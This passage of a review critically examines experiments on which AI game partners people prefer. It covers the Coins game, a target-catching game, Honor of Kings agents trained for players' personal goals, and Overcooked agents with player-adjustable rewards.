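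The comparison of score and warmth puts score at a disadvantage. Participants saw only the last three coins collected, not a running total, so many can't have known exactly how they had scored with each agent. The warmth ratings came from the participants themselves, often within a minute of their stated preferences, so a general liking for an agent may have raised both its rating and the preference for it. Being asked about warmth just before choosing may also have led people to base their choice on it. The model that uses only the agents' identities avoids these problems because it includes nothing that participants reported. It fitted better than the score model by AIC in all three studies, though only slightly in Study 1.

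The change in payoffs probably explains why score predicted so much less in Study 2 than in Study 1. The new rules add 2 points to a participant's score for every coin that either player collects. The number of coins collected depends partly on luck, and it rises when a greedy agent takes every coin it can. The new score is therefore a poorer guide to how the agent treated the participant.

### Why people favoured clumsy agents

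In the first two studies, when people found two agents equally warm, each extra point of perceived competence lowered the odds of preferring an agent by about a fifth. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer agents they saw as warm and competent.

In Coins, people have a good reason to prefer a clumsy selfish co-player to a steady one. If the steady agent takes six of a participant's coins in a round and the clumsy one takes three, the participant in Study 1 loses 12 points with the first and 6 with the second, a difference of 60 cents. Competence and harm therefore vary together among the selfish agents, and people may have preferred the clumsy one simply because they lost less to it. McKee and colleagues describe no other case in which people preferred a clumsy agent to a steady one of the same kind.

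Even a prosocial agent's skill does little to help the participant. Under the rules of Study 1, nothing an agent does can add to the participant's score, so participants would score the most with a co-player that stood still and left every coin. In the later studies, the agent earns the participant 2 points by collecting a coin of its own colour, but the participant would have earned 3 by collecting it first. One participant wrote that an agent "wasn't very smart" and admitted stealing its coins because it was easy. In most joint work, a skilled colleague gets more done for everyone, so a preference for clumsy partners in Coins is weak evidence about such work.

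The researchers added score to the model to separate dislike of competence from dislike of losing points. Perceived competence still counted against an agent, with each additional standard deviation multiplying the odds by 0.85 in Study 1 and 0.80 in Study 2. When people earned the same score with two agents that seemed equally warm, they still tended to prefer the one they thought less competent, so lost points can't be the whole explanation.

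Score is a poor measure of harm. In Study 1, a participant who collects 12 coins and loses 3 to the agent finishes with 6 points, as does one who collects 6 and loses none. The model treats the two rounds as equal, although the agent harmed only the first participant. Including the number of coins the agent took from the participant would have been a more direct test. The warmth rating captures some of this harm, but a five-point scale is unlikely to capture all of it.

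The competence rating also reflects more than skill. In Study 2, participants rated the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones (3.35 against 3.09), perhaps because the selfish agents collected more coins. In their journal version, McKee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have led people to see the game as a contest and selfishness as a sign of competence. If so, some of the apparent dislike of competent agents is dislike of selfish ones. They also note that they tested only a few settings and that the result may not hold in others.

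A single odds ratio for competence is also appropriate only if people value competence equally in all four agents. Research on how people judge one another suggests that they don't. In one study by Landy and colleagues, 640 people read about characters with good or bad aims. Competence improved readers' impressions of well-meaning characters by 1.63 standard deviations, but of ill-meaning ones by only 0.14. An earlier experiment had shown competent characters succeeding and incompetent ones failing, so its readers may have been judging the outcome. Landy and colleagues described the characters' ability without saying whether they succeeded. Coins resembles the earlier experiment, because participants see an agent's ability only through the coins it takes. Since competence slightly improved impressions of even ill-meaning characters, bad intentions alone don't explain why it counted against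 the agents in Coins, but actual harm could.

Study 3 also fits the harm explanation. The competence rating no longer predicted the choice (p = 0.88), but people still favoured the clumsy selfish agent over the steady selfish one. In Studies 2 and 3, people described agents they had rated as competent in slightly more positive words, which would be unlikely if they disliked competence itself.

A later experiment, in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), varied warmth and competence independently. The experimenters gave 400 US residents 10 tokens each and let them send any number to another player, described as a human or an AI agent. Whatever a participant sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. To vary warmth, the instructions called the other player either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent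 who wants what's best for themselves. To vary competence, they rated the player's skill as 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants sent more to skilled players than to unskilled ones (5.56 tokens against 4.89), and much more to partners than to opponents (6.31 against 4.16). They did not send less to skilled opponents than to unskilled ones.

However, the effect of skill was small (p = 0.04), and each token was worth only a penny. Participants also read in the instructions what the other player wanted, so they may have sent more to a player with good intentions because they expected to get the money back. The amount they sent measures trust, and they might still have preferred to play with someone else. Even so, the result for warmth matches the one from Coins, and the experiment suggests that the odd result for competence in Coins comes from that game.

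### What the choice to play alone measures

In Study 3, a participant with average ratings and an average score kept the agent at odds of 1.18 to 1, or about 54% of the time, so many people chose to play alone. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a more recent experiment in another setting, people choosing among AI advisers could also decline AI help altogether. They declined more often when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise on the same task.

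The choice in Coins also affected participants' pay, but it isn't obvious which option paid better. With the published settings, about 18 coins appear in a round (121 squares × 300 time steps × 0.0005). If the same number appear when the participant plays alone, a quick player who collects them all scores 54 points, or $1.08 at the rate used in Study 2. With a prosocial agent, if each player collects nine coins of their own colour, the participant scores 45. With a selfish agent that takes nine coins, half of them the participant's colour, the participant scores about 36. A quick player therefore earns most alone, but a slow player who would collect only nine coins alone scores 27 and would do better with either agent.

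Participants had little chance to work this out. They had played alone only in a short tutorial, in a smaller room, which ended after five coins. Someone who left a selfish agent may have disliked it, or may have guessed, rightly or wrongly, that leaving would pay. Points did influence the choice. According to the model based on score alone, the odds of keeping the agent were

$$0.16 \times 1.06^{\text{score}}$$

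Participants who had scored 20 points kept the agent about a third of the time, while those who had scored 45 kept it about 70% of the time.

Keeping an agent doesn't always mean that a person likes it. A prosocial agent leaves the participant's coins alone and does little to protect its own, so a selfish participant has good reason to keep it. McKee and colleagues mention earlier research in which people readily exploited a benevolent AI, but some of their own participants felt guilty about it. One wrote of an agent that was too nice, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". A participant who feels guilty might even leave an agent they regard as kind. To distinguish these motives, a researcher would need to know how many of the agent's coins each participant took before and after the choice.

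The conclusion is also limited because participants could not swap the agent for another agent or a person. Those who chose to play alone may have disliked this agent in particular or may have wanted no co-player at all. They had also played with the agent for only one minute, and their choice affected only one more. The researchers compare this to a commuter who tries a few rides in self-driving cars before giving up driving. Adopting a system at work usually takes longer and is harder to reverse, and people may come to tolerate an agent's habits or tire of them.

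McKee and colleagues find "a close correspondence" between stated and revealed preferences. What they report of the agents' order supports this, and the odds ratios for warmth are similar. But no participant gave both kinds of answer, so we can't tell from these studies whether people who say they prefer an agent would keep it. Besides giving the answer consequences, Study 3 had participants meet one agent instead of four, answer once after a single round instead of after every second round, and compare the agent with playing alone instead of with another agent. These changes could have hidden a real difference between what people say and what they choose, or produced the difference that appeared in the effect of competence. With only one yes or no from each person, Study 3 might also have missed an effect as small as the one in Study 2. A stricter test would have the same people state a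 preference between two agents and then pick one of them for the next paid round.

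## Catching moving targets: agents that give way to the player

In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, unlike in Coins, a target adds the same number of points to the team's score whoever catches it. People still cared a good deal about who caught what. The study, first released in February 2025, used small planning programs as agents. They were written for this one game and do not learn or talk.

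### A shared score and a limited supply

The person and the agent each move around a circular arena. Targets enter at the edge, cross in a straight line at a constant speed and leave. They are worth up to 15 points, and low-value targets are more common than high-value ones. The person clicks on a target and the game steers them to intercept it, so playing well depends mostly on choosing which targets to chase. Markers show which target each player is chasing, and a panel beside the arena shows the person's score, the agent's score and the team's score.

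Catching targets quickly does not bring new ones sooner, because the game replaces a caught target only when it would have left the arena. If both players chase the same target, one of them wastes the trip. The risk of this is high when the arena holds at most 5 targets and low when it holds up to 15. Mayer and colleagues tested both densities.

Each person played a three-minute round with each of two agents at one density, then did the same at the other density. The agents had new colours in the second pair of rounds, so people had reason to think they were meeting four different bots. After each pair of rounds, people rated both agents on eight statements, chose the one they preferred and explained why in writing. Everyone received $5 regardless of the team score or which agent they chose, so the choice is a stated preference.

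### One planner, five agents

All five agents use the same planner. It adds up the points for every possible sequence of up to three catches and follows the best one. Later catches count for less because a better target may appear in the meantime. The planner multiplies their value by $0.9^K$, where $K$ is the number of new targets expected by then, so a 10-point target counts as 8.1 points if two new targets are expected before the agent goes for it. The planner recalculates constantly but switches only to a plan worth at least 20% more. In pilot tests, agents that switched more readily had seemed erratic to people.

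The Ignorant agent is this planner with no information about what the person has clicked, so it may set off for a target that the person has almost reached. The Omit agent has this information and removes the person's target from its plans, along with any others the person will pick up on the way. If the person clicks on a target that Omit is already chasing, Omit turns away.

The other three agents each add one rule to Omit:

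- Divide splits the arena in half and considers only targets it can catch in the half where the person is not. The dividing line turns as the person moves.
- Delay pauses after each catch for about as long as the person has recently taken to pick a new target. This stops it from outscoring the person merely by reacting faster.
- Bottom-Feeder reverses the point values and goes for the cheapest targets first, leaving the valuable ones to the person.

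Because the agents differ by one rule at a time, we can tell what people responded to more easily than with the Hanabi agents. But Omit differs from Ignorant both in keeping out of the person's way and in letting the person claim any target with a click, which gives them some control over where it goes. People may have preferred Omit for either reason, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Which agents people chose

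The table shows how often people chose each agent, averaged over its four possible rivals.

| Agent | Rule | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Omit, and stays in the other half | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Omit, and pauses like the person | 50% | 54% |
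| Bottom-Feeder | Omit, and takes the cheapest targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent's unpopularity had little to do with its teams' scores. With 5 targets, its teams scored highest and Omit's were close behind. With 15, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. In both cases, the Ignorant agent collected more points than any other agent, while its human partners collected the fewest. Omit collected fewer points than the Ignorant agent, but its partners collected more, by about the same amount. Giving way therefore reduced the team's score only slightly, if at all, and made the agent about three times as popular.

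With 5 targets, people rated the Ignorant agent as competent as Divide and Delay, yet about three-quarters or more chose those two over it. They also said they understood all five agents' intentions about equally well, probably because of the markers, so differences in communication don't explain the choices. One participant wrote that a rival bot "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

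With 15 targets, people scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, yet they chose it less than half the time and rated it the least competent of the five agents. Points were therefore not all that mattered to them. An agent that fetches low-value targets is useful when targets are scarce, but when they are plentiful it is passing up better ones. Divide became more popular as Bottom-Feeder became less popular, perhaps because half an arena with 15 targets still offers plenty to chase, while half an arena with 5 may offer almost nothing.

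These percentages also allow a check on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that preferences chain together. With 5 targets, 82% of people chose Omit over Ignorant and 56% chose Bottom-Feeder over Omit. Multiplying the odds gives a prediction for Bottom-Feeder over Ignorant:

$$\frac{0.82}{0.18}\times\frac{0.56}{0.44}\approx 4.56\times 1.27\approx 5.8$$

Odds of 5.8 to 1 correspond to 85%, and 82% of people actually chose Bottom-Feeder. With fewer than 30 people per pair, the three-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

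The model does worse in the crowded arena. There, 71% chose Divide over Omit and 84% chose Omit over Bottom-Feeder. From these figures the model predicts that 93% would choose Divide over Bottom-Feeder, but only 61% did. Small samples may account for much of the gap, since each percentage has a standard error of 7 to 9 points. But Omit and Bottom-Feeder differ only in which targets they value, so people comparing those two were judging only Bottom-Feeder's least appealing trait. That trait may have been less obvious when they compared Bottom-Feeder with Divide.

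### Steals and unequal scores

Mayer and colleagues used a logistic regression to explain the choices from five objective measures: the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between them, the number of "steals" (targets that the person marked first but the agent caught) and how often the two players' paths crossed. They report the evidence for each measure as a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 7 means the data are seven times as probable if the measure matters as if it does not. The researchers count values above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and below one-third as evidence that the measure does not matter.

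People disliked having targets stolen when targets were scarce (Bayes factor about 8,100). With 15 targets, the evidence was inconclusive (Bayes factor 2.5). A player who loses a target when there are many can soon find another.

People also favored an agent less when the gap between its score and theirs was wide, with Bayes factors of 7 at the lower density and 272 at the higher. Mayer and colleagues interpret this as inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that economists also find between people. They add that people minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from comparing the average scores of only five agents at each density.

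The researchers also conclude that neither player's own score drove people's choices, but this goes further than the evidence. The Bayes factors for the two scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, which is inconclusive by the researchers' own standard. The scores also determine the gap, which equals the agent's score minus the person's whenever the agent is ahead. The more often the agent is ahead, the harder it is to tell from the regression whether a person dislikes inequality or wants more points for themselves and fewer for the agent.

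Comparing Delay with Omit tests more directly whether unequal scores were people's main complaint. Delay differs from Omit only in that it pauses to narrow the score gap, and with 5 targets people scored more points with it than with any other agent. If unequal scores were the main complaint, people should have preferred Delay, but 77% chose Omit with 5 targets and 65% with 15. A pausing agent may look idle or slow-witted, which may have outweighed any benefit from a fairer score.

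### Why ratings predicted choices better

Using the objective measures, the regression correctly predicted 62% of choices at each density. Using people's ratings of the agents, it correctly predicted 84% with 5 targets and 81% with 15. In both cases, the researchers tested the regression on choices they had not used to fit it.

Someone could roughly match the 62% accuracy by always betting against the Ignorant agent and tossing a coin for pairs without it. The Ignorant agent appears in four of the ten pairs and lost about four-fifths of those contests, so this strategy would be right about 62% of the time with 5 targets and 61% with 15, assuming equal numbers of people in each pair. The objective measures may therefore do little more than identify the Ignorant agent, and they don't explain why someone would prefer one considerate agent to another.

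People gave these ratings just before choosing, which was also a weakness of the warmth ratings in Coins. Two of the statements, that the bot was fun to play with and that it was easy to play with, are almost statements of preference. The high accuracy shows that people's ratings were consistent with their choices, but it is much weaker evidence about what in the agents' behaviour led to those answers.

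The most predictive ratings also changed with density. With 5 targets, they were feeling like a team and having a similar playing style, and with 15 they were fun and ease. People may want different things in the two situations, or the change may come from the regression. Ratings of an agent tend to rise and fall together, so small differences in the data can shift weight from one rating to another. Competence ratings had no clear effect at either density, whereas in Coins they counted slightly against an agent.

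In the model for 15 targets, people also tended to choose whichever agent they met first, with odds of about 2.9 to 1 when ratings were equal. Mayer and colleagues counterbalanced the order, so no agent gained from this preference overall.

### Do people want to contribute?

Mayer and colleagues conclude that people prefer agents that let them contribute meaningfully to the team. This would explain why they disliked the Ignorant agent, which took over the game. But agreement with one of the eight statements, "I contributed more to the team's performance", did not clearly predict which agent people chose at either density. With few targets, people leaned slightly towards the agent with which they felt they had contributed less. The statement is an imperfect test, since a person can want a meaningful share of the work without wanting a larger one.

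The display may also have created some of the concern with shares. It showed the person's score and the agent's score throughout, and the questionnaire then asked who had contributed more. In many jobs nobody keeps such a tally. Hiding the separate scores from half the participants would show how much the dislike of unequal scores depends on seeing them.

Other experiments have let people decide how much to do. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), students followed moving dots on a screen. Six of the 19 dots were targets, but all 19 looked identical once they began to move. Students chose which targets to track, and a computer partner tracked the rest. Either partner's correct answers each earned the team a point, and each mistake lost one. In one version, 26 students learned beforehand that the computer never made mistakes, so they could safely have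 left every target to it. They still tracked 2.2 targets on average, compared with 3.35 when they worked alone.

People may have kept some targets because they wanted to contribute, because they didn't want to sit idle for 11 seconds at a time, or because they felt obliged to do the task they were being paid for. To find out, Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, offered a puzzle to anyone who handed over all six targets. When each solved puzzle could earn 10 cents, students handed over everything in 51% of trials if they had heard nothing about the computer's accuracy, and in 82% if they knew it was flawless. When they knew it was flawless but the puzzles paid nothing, the figure was 57%. Even these unpaid puzzles led students to give up 68% of their usual load, 32 percentage points more than without puzzles.

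Much of the apparent wish to contribute was therefore a wish to have something to do. The puzzle may also have reassured students that the experimenter did not mind if they stopped tracking. Either explanation could apply to the target game, where a person whose agent catches everything has nothing else to do for three minutes. The comparison is limited because tracking dots is tiring while chasing targets is meant to be fun, and people presumably give up chores more readily than games.

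A further experiment raises doubts about inequality aversion towards machines. Wahn and Wiese's *Play fair* repeated the dot-tracking task but told students that their partner, again a program, was a person in another room. Of the 24 students in the analysis, 18 said they had aimed for an equal split out of fairness. Students in the earlier study had kept fewer targets for themselves when they knew the partner was a computer, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Students also thought the supposed person could track about four targets and the computer more than six, so they may have divided the work by ability.

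People can mind when a program outscores them even if they feel little duty to share work equally with it, because work and credit are different things. They may be glad to let a machine do most of the work and still dislike watching it collect most of the points.

### Agents trained to advance the player's own goals

Omit gives way to the player over single targets. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further and trained agents to help players get what they personally wanted from a game, even if that made winning somewhat less likely. They used Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. One person played with four agents against a fixed team.

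The researchers, most of them at the technology company Tencent, first asked 30 experienced players about their goals. More players named a high "MVP score", a rating of their individual performance, than named winning. They also wanted to take part in team fights, have spectacular moments such as double kills, and gather resources.

Gao and colleagues then took Wukong, an agent trained to win, and trained it further to support these four personal goals. The obvious method is to reward the agent whenever the player achieves one of them, but then it also gets credit for things the player would have achieved anyway. An agent trained like this followed the player around the map for whole games and won far less often. So the researchers rewarded only the agent's own contribution, which they called the human gain:

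$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[G^H \mid s,a\right]-V_H(s)$$

Here $G^H$ is the player's future progress towards their goals, and its expected value depends on the situation $s$ and the agent's action $a$. $V_H(s)$ is the progress the player could expect from the same situation with the original Wukong. Suppose a player is after a monster that yields a resource, and would get the resource half the time with the original Wukong as a teammate. If the new agent stands aside and the player is certain to get the resource, the gain is half the resource's value. The new agent learned to seek such gains while keeping its original objective. During training, a program that imitates human players stood in for the player.

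Each of the 30 players then played 20 matches, some with Wukong and some with the new agent, without knowing which. After each match they rated their teammates from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), where 3 meant about as good as human teammates.

| | Top 1% of players: Wukong | Top 1% of players: new agent | Top 30% of players: Wukong | Top 30% of players: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
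| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups liked the new agent much better, although they won less often with it. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches per column, which would mean that the stronger group won 78 matches with the old agent and 70 with the new one, while the weaker group won 51 and 45. Differences of that size could be chance, but the win rate also fell slightly over 10,000 simulated games with each agent, so the new agent probably does lower the win rate.

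However, winning five percentage points less often cost players only about 10 cents a match, since they received $5 a match and another $2 for a win. Over ten matches with each agent, the difference was half a win, which few players could have noticed. The ratings show that people enjoyed the new agent despite slightly worse results, but they don't show that people would knowingly trade wins for a better personal score.

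The instructions may have widened the difference in ratings, because the researchers told players that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong wasn't trained to do this, so players may have rated it lower for not helping as promised. After every match, players also had to say how much the agent had helped with those goals, which would remind them to look for that help.

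The new agent stayed closer to the player than Wukong did, gave more support in fights and left resources alone, so the study can't show which of these differences people valued. One recorded episode resembles the steals in the target game. Wukong competed with a player for a monster, while the new agent let the player have it. But the players' goals don't fit a general dislike of unequal scores, because someone who wants a high personal rating more than a win is hoping to stand out from the team. This fits better with Mayer and colleagues' observation that people minded being behind the agent more than being ahead of it.

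## Overcooked: setting the partner's behaviour

Gao and colleagues asked players about their goals, then trained an agent to support them. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) instead gave players controls for telling the agent which jobs to do. Their experiments used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two chefs share a small kitchen. To make a soup, the chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both earn the same reward for each soup, whoever did the work. The chefs cannot talk to or walk through each other, so in a narrow kitchen they easily get in each other's way.

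### Earlier studies: which partner did you prefer?

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted Overcooked for research and had 60 people each play with one of three agents. An agent trained with a model of human play scored higher with people than agents trained only with other AIs. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with AIs tended to move as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues measured only the score, which reflects the time lost in collisions but not how much they annoyed people.

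*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) added a preference question. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute rounds with a changing series of agents and earned 10 cents a dish. After every second round, they rated which of their last two partners they preferred on a five-point scale, as players later did in Coins. The agent that scored highest with people was also the one they liked best. It had trained with 32 self-play agents, each saved at three levels of skill. Players also preferred an agent trained with a model that imitated human play to one trained in a population of AIs, although the two delivered similar numbers of dishes with people.

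Later studies changed the question, and all of them measured stated preferences. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people rated their agreement with "I would like to collaborate with this AI in future Overcooked tasks". In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 people ranked pairs of agents separately on fluency, preference and understanding. In *CooT* (2025), players dragged pictures of the agents into order, but the instructions told them to judge "cooperation ability", and a player may consider one agent more able and still prefer another.

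As in the target game, the highest-scoring agent is not always the best liked. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), 80 people gave higher average ratings to agents trained in many different kitchens than to the agent they scored highest with. The better-liked agents collided with people less often. But in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people gave the highest-scoring agent the best ratings for adapting to them and the lowest for frustrating them and getting in their way.

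In all these studies, the researchers decided how each agent would behave, and the players could influence it only by how they played.

### An agent with adjustable rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually pursues one fixed reward. In behaviour shaping, the method McDonald and Gonzalez developed, the agent also receives extra rewards for particular actions, and the size of these rewards changes from game to game. Its reward at time $t$ is

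$$r'_t = R(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\psi_k(s_t,a_t\mid\omega_k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen and $a_t$ is what the two chefs do. $R$ is the ordinary reward, 1 point to each chef whenever either delivers a soup. Each $\psi_k$ is an extra reward for one behaviour, and $\omega_k$ is its weight. The Overcooked agent received extra rewards of $\omega_1$ for delivering a soup, $\omega_2$ for putting an onion in a pot and $\omega_3$ for putting soup in a dish, but only for its own actions.

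At the start of each training game, the program drew every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent could observe the weights, so it learned to behave differently depending on their values. After training, a person could choose the weights and get the corresponding behaviour without retraining the agent.

Players in the second experiment had two controls. "Delivering Dishes" set both $\omega_1$ and $\omega_3$, and "Onions in Pot" set $\omega_2$. Players could set each one to Discourage (−1), Neutral (0) or Encourage (+1), which gives nine combinations. The table shows what the agent earns from one soup, depending on who does the work, when a player discourages delivering dishes and encourages putting onions in the pot.

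| Who does the work | Soup delivered | Three onions | Dishing up and delivering | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything | +1 | +3 | −2 | 2 |
| Agent adds the onions, player does the rest | +1 | +3 | 0 | 4 |
| Player adds the onions, agent does the rest | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Player does everything | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent earns most by filling the pot and leaving the soup to the player. With both controls at Neutral, it would earn 1 point in every row, so it could do whichever job got the soup out fastest. Because the extra rewards are so large (three onions are worth three times as much as the soup), an agent may keep to its encouraged job even when the team would score more if it switched.

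The player can also use this control only before the round, by setting the agent's priorities. The agent then decides every move itself. Setting priorities this way resembles choosing a preset "play" for an automated system, as some operators do, and it takes almost no effort. A control that needed attention during the round might be less popular.

### Experiment 1: the controls hidden

McDonald and Gonzalez first checked whether the adjustable agent was a good partner when nobody adjusted it. They set all its weights to zero and compared it with an ordinary self-play agent. Each of 59 people made ten comparisons, two in each of five kitchens. In each comparison, the person played a 45-second round with each agent and then had to choose between the two.

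Teams with the adjustable agent scored significantly more in four of the five kitchens, and most players preferred it in the same four. Training with random weights probably helped by giving the agent experience with many styles of play. The exception was Forced Coordination, where a wall separates the chefs. The player can only pass onions and dishes across, and the agent has to do all the cooking and delivering. Changing the weights can't change how the two share the work, so the agent gains little from the varied training.

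Scores and preferences rose together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether players liked anything about the agent besides the extra soups. The results do show that the partner in the second experiment was reasonably good even without controls.

### Experiment 2: controllable, fixed and hidden settings

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same trained agent:

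- Controllable: the player chose the settings before each round, and the screen displayed them throughout.
- Fixed: the program chose settings at random for each player and displayed them, but the player could not change them.
- Hidden: the program again chose settings at random, and the player did not see them.

The random settings never discouraged both jobs, since an agent with those settings would have little reason to act. Each person played in two of the five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with each of the three versions, then chose one version for a tenth round. They earned a bonus for each dish, so this choice is a revealed preference.

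McDonald and Gonzalez modelled these choices, accounting for the kitchen, the settings and each player's scores with the three partners. In every kitchen, the model predicted that most players would choose the controllable partner.

Players also rated the partner after each round, using sliders with 21 steps. The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings in a regression that included the kitchen and the settings. Effects marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

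| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (n.s.) | +0.18 (n.s.) |
| Controllable instead of hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

The comparison of fixed and hidden partners is one of the few in this literature that varies only communication. Both partners had random settings that players could not change, but players could see the fixed partner's settings. Seeing these settings made the partner seem much more predictable but hardly more enjoyable.

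Players rated controllable partners about 1.2 steps higher than fixed ones for both effectiveness and enjoyment, but found them only slightly more predictable. So players got most of the predictability from seeing the settings, and most of the enjoyment from being able to choose them.

McDonald and Gonzalez write that users "overwhelmingly preferred" AI teammates they could control. That describes the users' choices better than their ratings. The ratings increased by 1.39 steps, about 7% of the slider's length. Players' enjoyment of a round increased by about the same amount when the team delivered one extra dish.

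Another reason the choices are hard to interpret is that a player can give the controllable partner the same settings as the fixed one, or any others. Choosing it takes only a moment's effort, so even someone who cared only about the bonus would have good reason to pick it. To learn how much people value control, researchers have to make them give something up for it, as in the bargaining experiments on what people pay to keep control.

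Participants could also have guessed what the study was about, because they had completed a tutorial on using the controls and only one of the three partners let them use them. A demand effect could therefore have raised that partner's ratings, although it is less likely to explain which partner participants chose for a paid round.

### When a partner ignores its settings

After rounds with visible settings, players also rated how well the partner had followed those settings. McDonald and Gonzalez added this rating to a second regression, which covered only the fixed and controllable partners. If a partner followed its settings about as well as average, players rated it 0.94 steps more effective and 0.83 steps more enjoyable when they had chosen the settings themselves. Predictability ratings did not differ.

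Players liked both kinds of partner less when they thought it had ignored its settings, but the drop was larger for the controllable one. For each step lower on "followed its settings", enjoyment fell by 0.57 steps with a fixed partner and 0.73 with a controllable one. For effectiveness, the figures were 0.55 and 0.73. By this estimate, controls stop adding to enjoyment when a partner scores about five steps below average for following its settings (0.83 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 5.2). Below that, players would enjoy a controllable partner less than a fixed one with the same score.

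McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that deviations do more harm when the person specified the behaviour. People may well resent a control that doesn't work, but the fixed settings were random, so many players must have had a partner whose settings they didn't like. If such a partner deviated from its settings, it may have done something the player liked better. This would make deviations less annoying in a fixed partner, even if nobody cared who had chosen the settings.

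The ratings are also a poor record of what the agent did. A player who enjoyed the round may have been generous on every slider. An agent told to deliver dishes can't deliver any until there is soup in the pot, so a player who was slow to add the onions may have blamed the agent for standing idle.

### Do players give up points for predictability?

McDonald and Gonzalez expected players to use the controls to make their partner more predictable. An agent encouraged to do one job and discouraged from doing the other will mostly do the encouraged job, while an agent encouraged to do both may do either. McDonald and Gonzalez compared the settings players chose for the final round with the average score each combination had earned.

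| Kitchen | Difficulty | Settings players favoured | Compared with the best-scoring settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The chefs easily collide | One job encouraged, the other discouraged | Equal or lower score |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each chef is better placed for different jobs | One job encouraged, the other discouraged | Equal or lower score |
| Coordination Ring | The chefs must avoid blocking each other on a loop | One job encouraged, the other discouraged | Equal or lower score |
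| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round | Split between onions only and both jobs encouraged | Lower score |
| Forced Coordination | The agent must do both jobs | Both jobs encouraged | Not a test, since the agent has no job to leave to the player |

In three kitchens, players favoured the more predictable partner even though other settings would have earned at least as much. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value predictability over results.

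But players did not know the average scores. In each kitchen, they had tried at most three settings of their own and seen one fixed setting, out of nine possible combinations. A player who picks a lower-scoring setting without knowing a better one exists has not shown a willingness to give up points. The researchers could test whether players are willing to do so by displaying each combination's average score beside the controls.

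Players may also have wanted to divide the work. If the agent fills the pots and the player delivers, each has a clear job and neither has to keep checking on the other. One person who played with Strouse and colleagues' agents described this division and wrote that it "seemed to be the most efficient way to work". A player who wanted this would choose the same settings as one who simply likes predictable partners.

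Some players may have wanted a particular job for themselves. A later study, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), analysed data from 23 people who each played 20 rounds in Cramped Room with a self-play agent whose behaviour they could not adjust. Over time, the players delivered a larger share of the dishes themselves, but the team's total did not change significantly. They seemed to prefer delivering to fetching onions, perhaps because the score goes up when a dish is delivered. Anyone with that preference has a reason to discourage the agent from delivering, whether or not they care about predictability.

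The ratings in the 2025 experiment are also evidence against a strong preference for predictability. Players found the fixed partner much more predictable than the hidden one but did not enjoy it significantly more. Predictability may matter only when the partner predictably does something the player wants.

### Control or the wanted behaviour?

The same problem affects the main result. Players with controls could choose their partner's behaviour, but they also got a partner that did the job they wanted. Players with a fixed partner had no choice, and got a partner that suited them only by luck. McDonald and Gonzalez included the settings in their regressions, which removes any advantage that some settings have for players in general, but not the advantage of having settings that suit a particular player.

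An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Half of the players want to deliver and half want to fill the pots. Everyone rates their enjoyment at 14 if the partner does the other job and at 10 if it competes for the same one. Having control does not itself affect anyone's rating. With a controllable partner, all players choose the setting that suits them, so the average is 14. With random fixed settings, half of the players get an unsuitable partner, so the average is 12. The same gap appears if the researchers look only at partners that fill the pots, because all the players who chose such a partner like it, but only half of those who got one by chance do. The regression would therefore show a two-point benefit of control, which is more than the actual experiment found.

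Agent designers need to know which explanation is right. If people want only the behaviour, an agent that worked out their wishes by watching them would satisfy them as well as one with controls. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked with tomatoes, in which a player might prefer to cook tomato soup even if onion soup is worth more. An agent trained only with partners that maximise the score can ruin this plan by adding onions. An agent that notices the player's preference can help with the tomatoes without offering any settings. But if people value control for its own sake, even an agent that always guessed correctly would not fully satisfy them.

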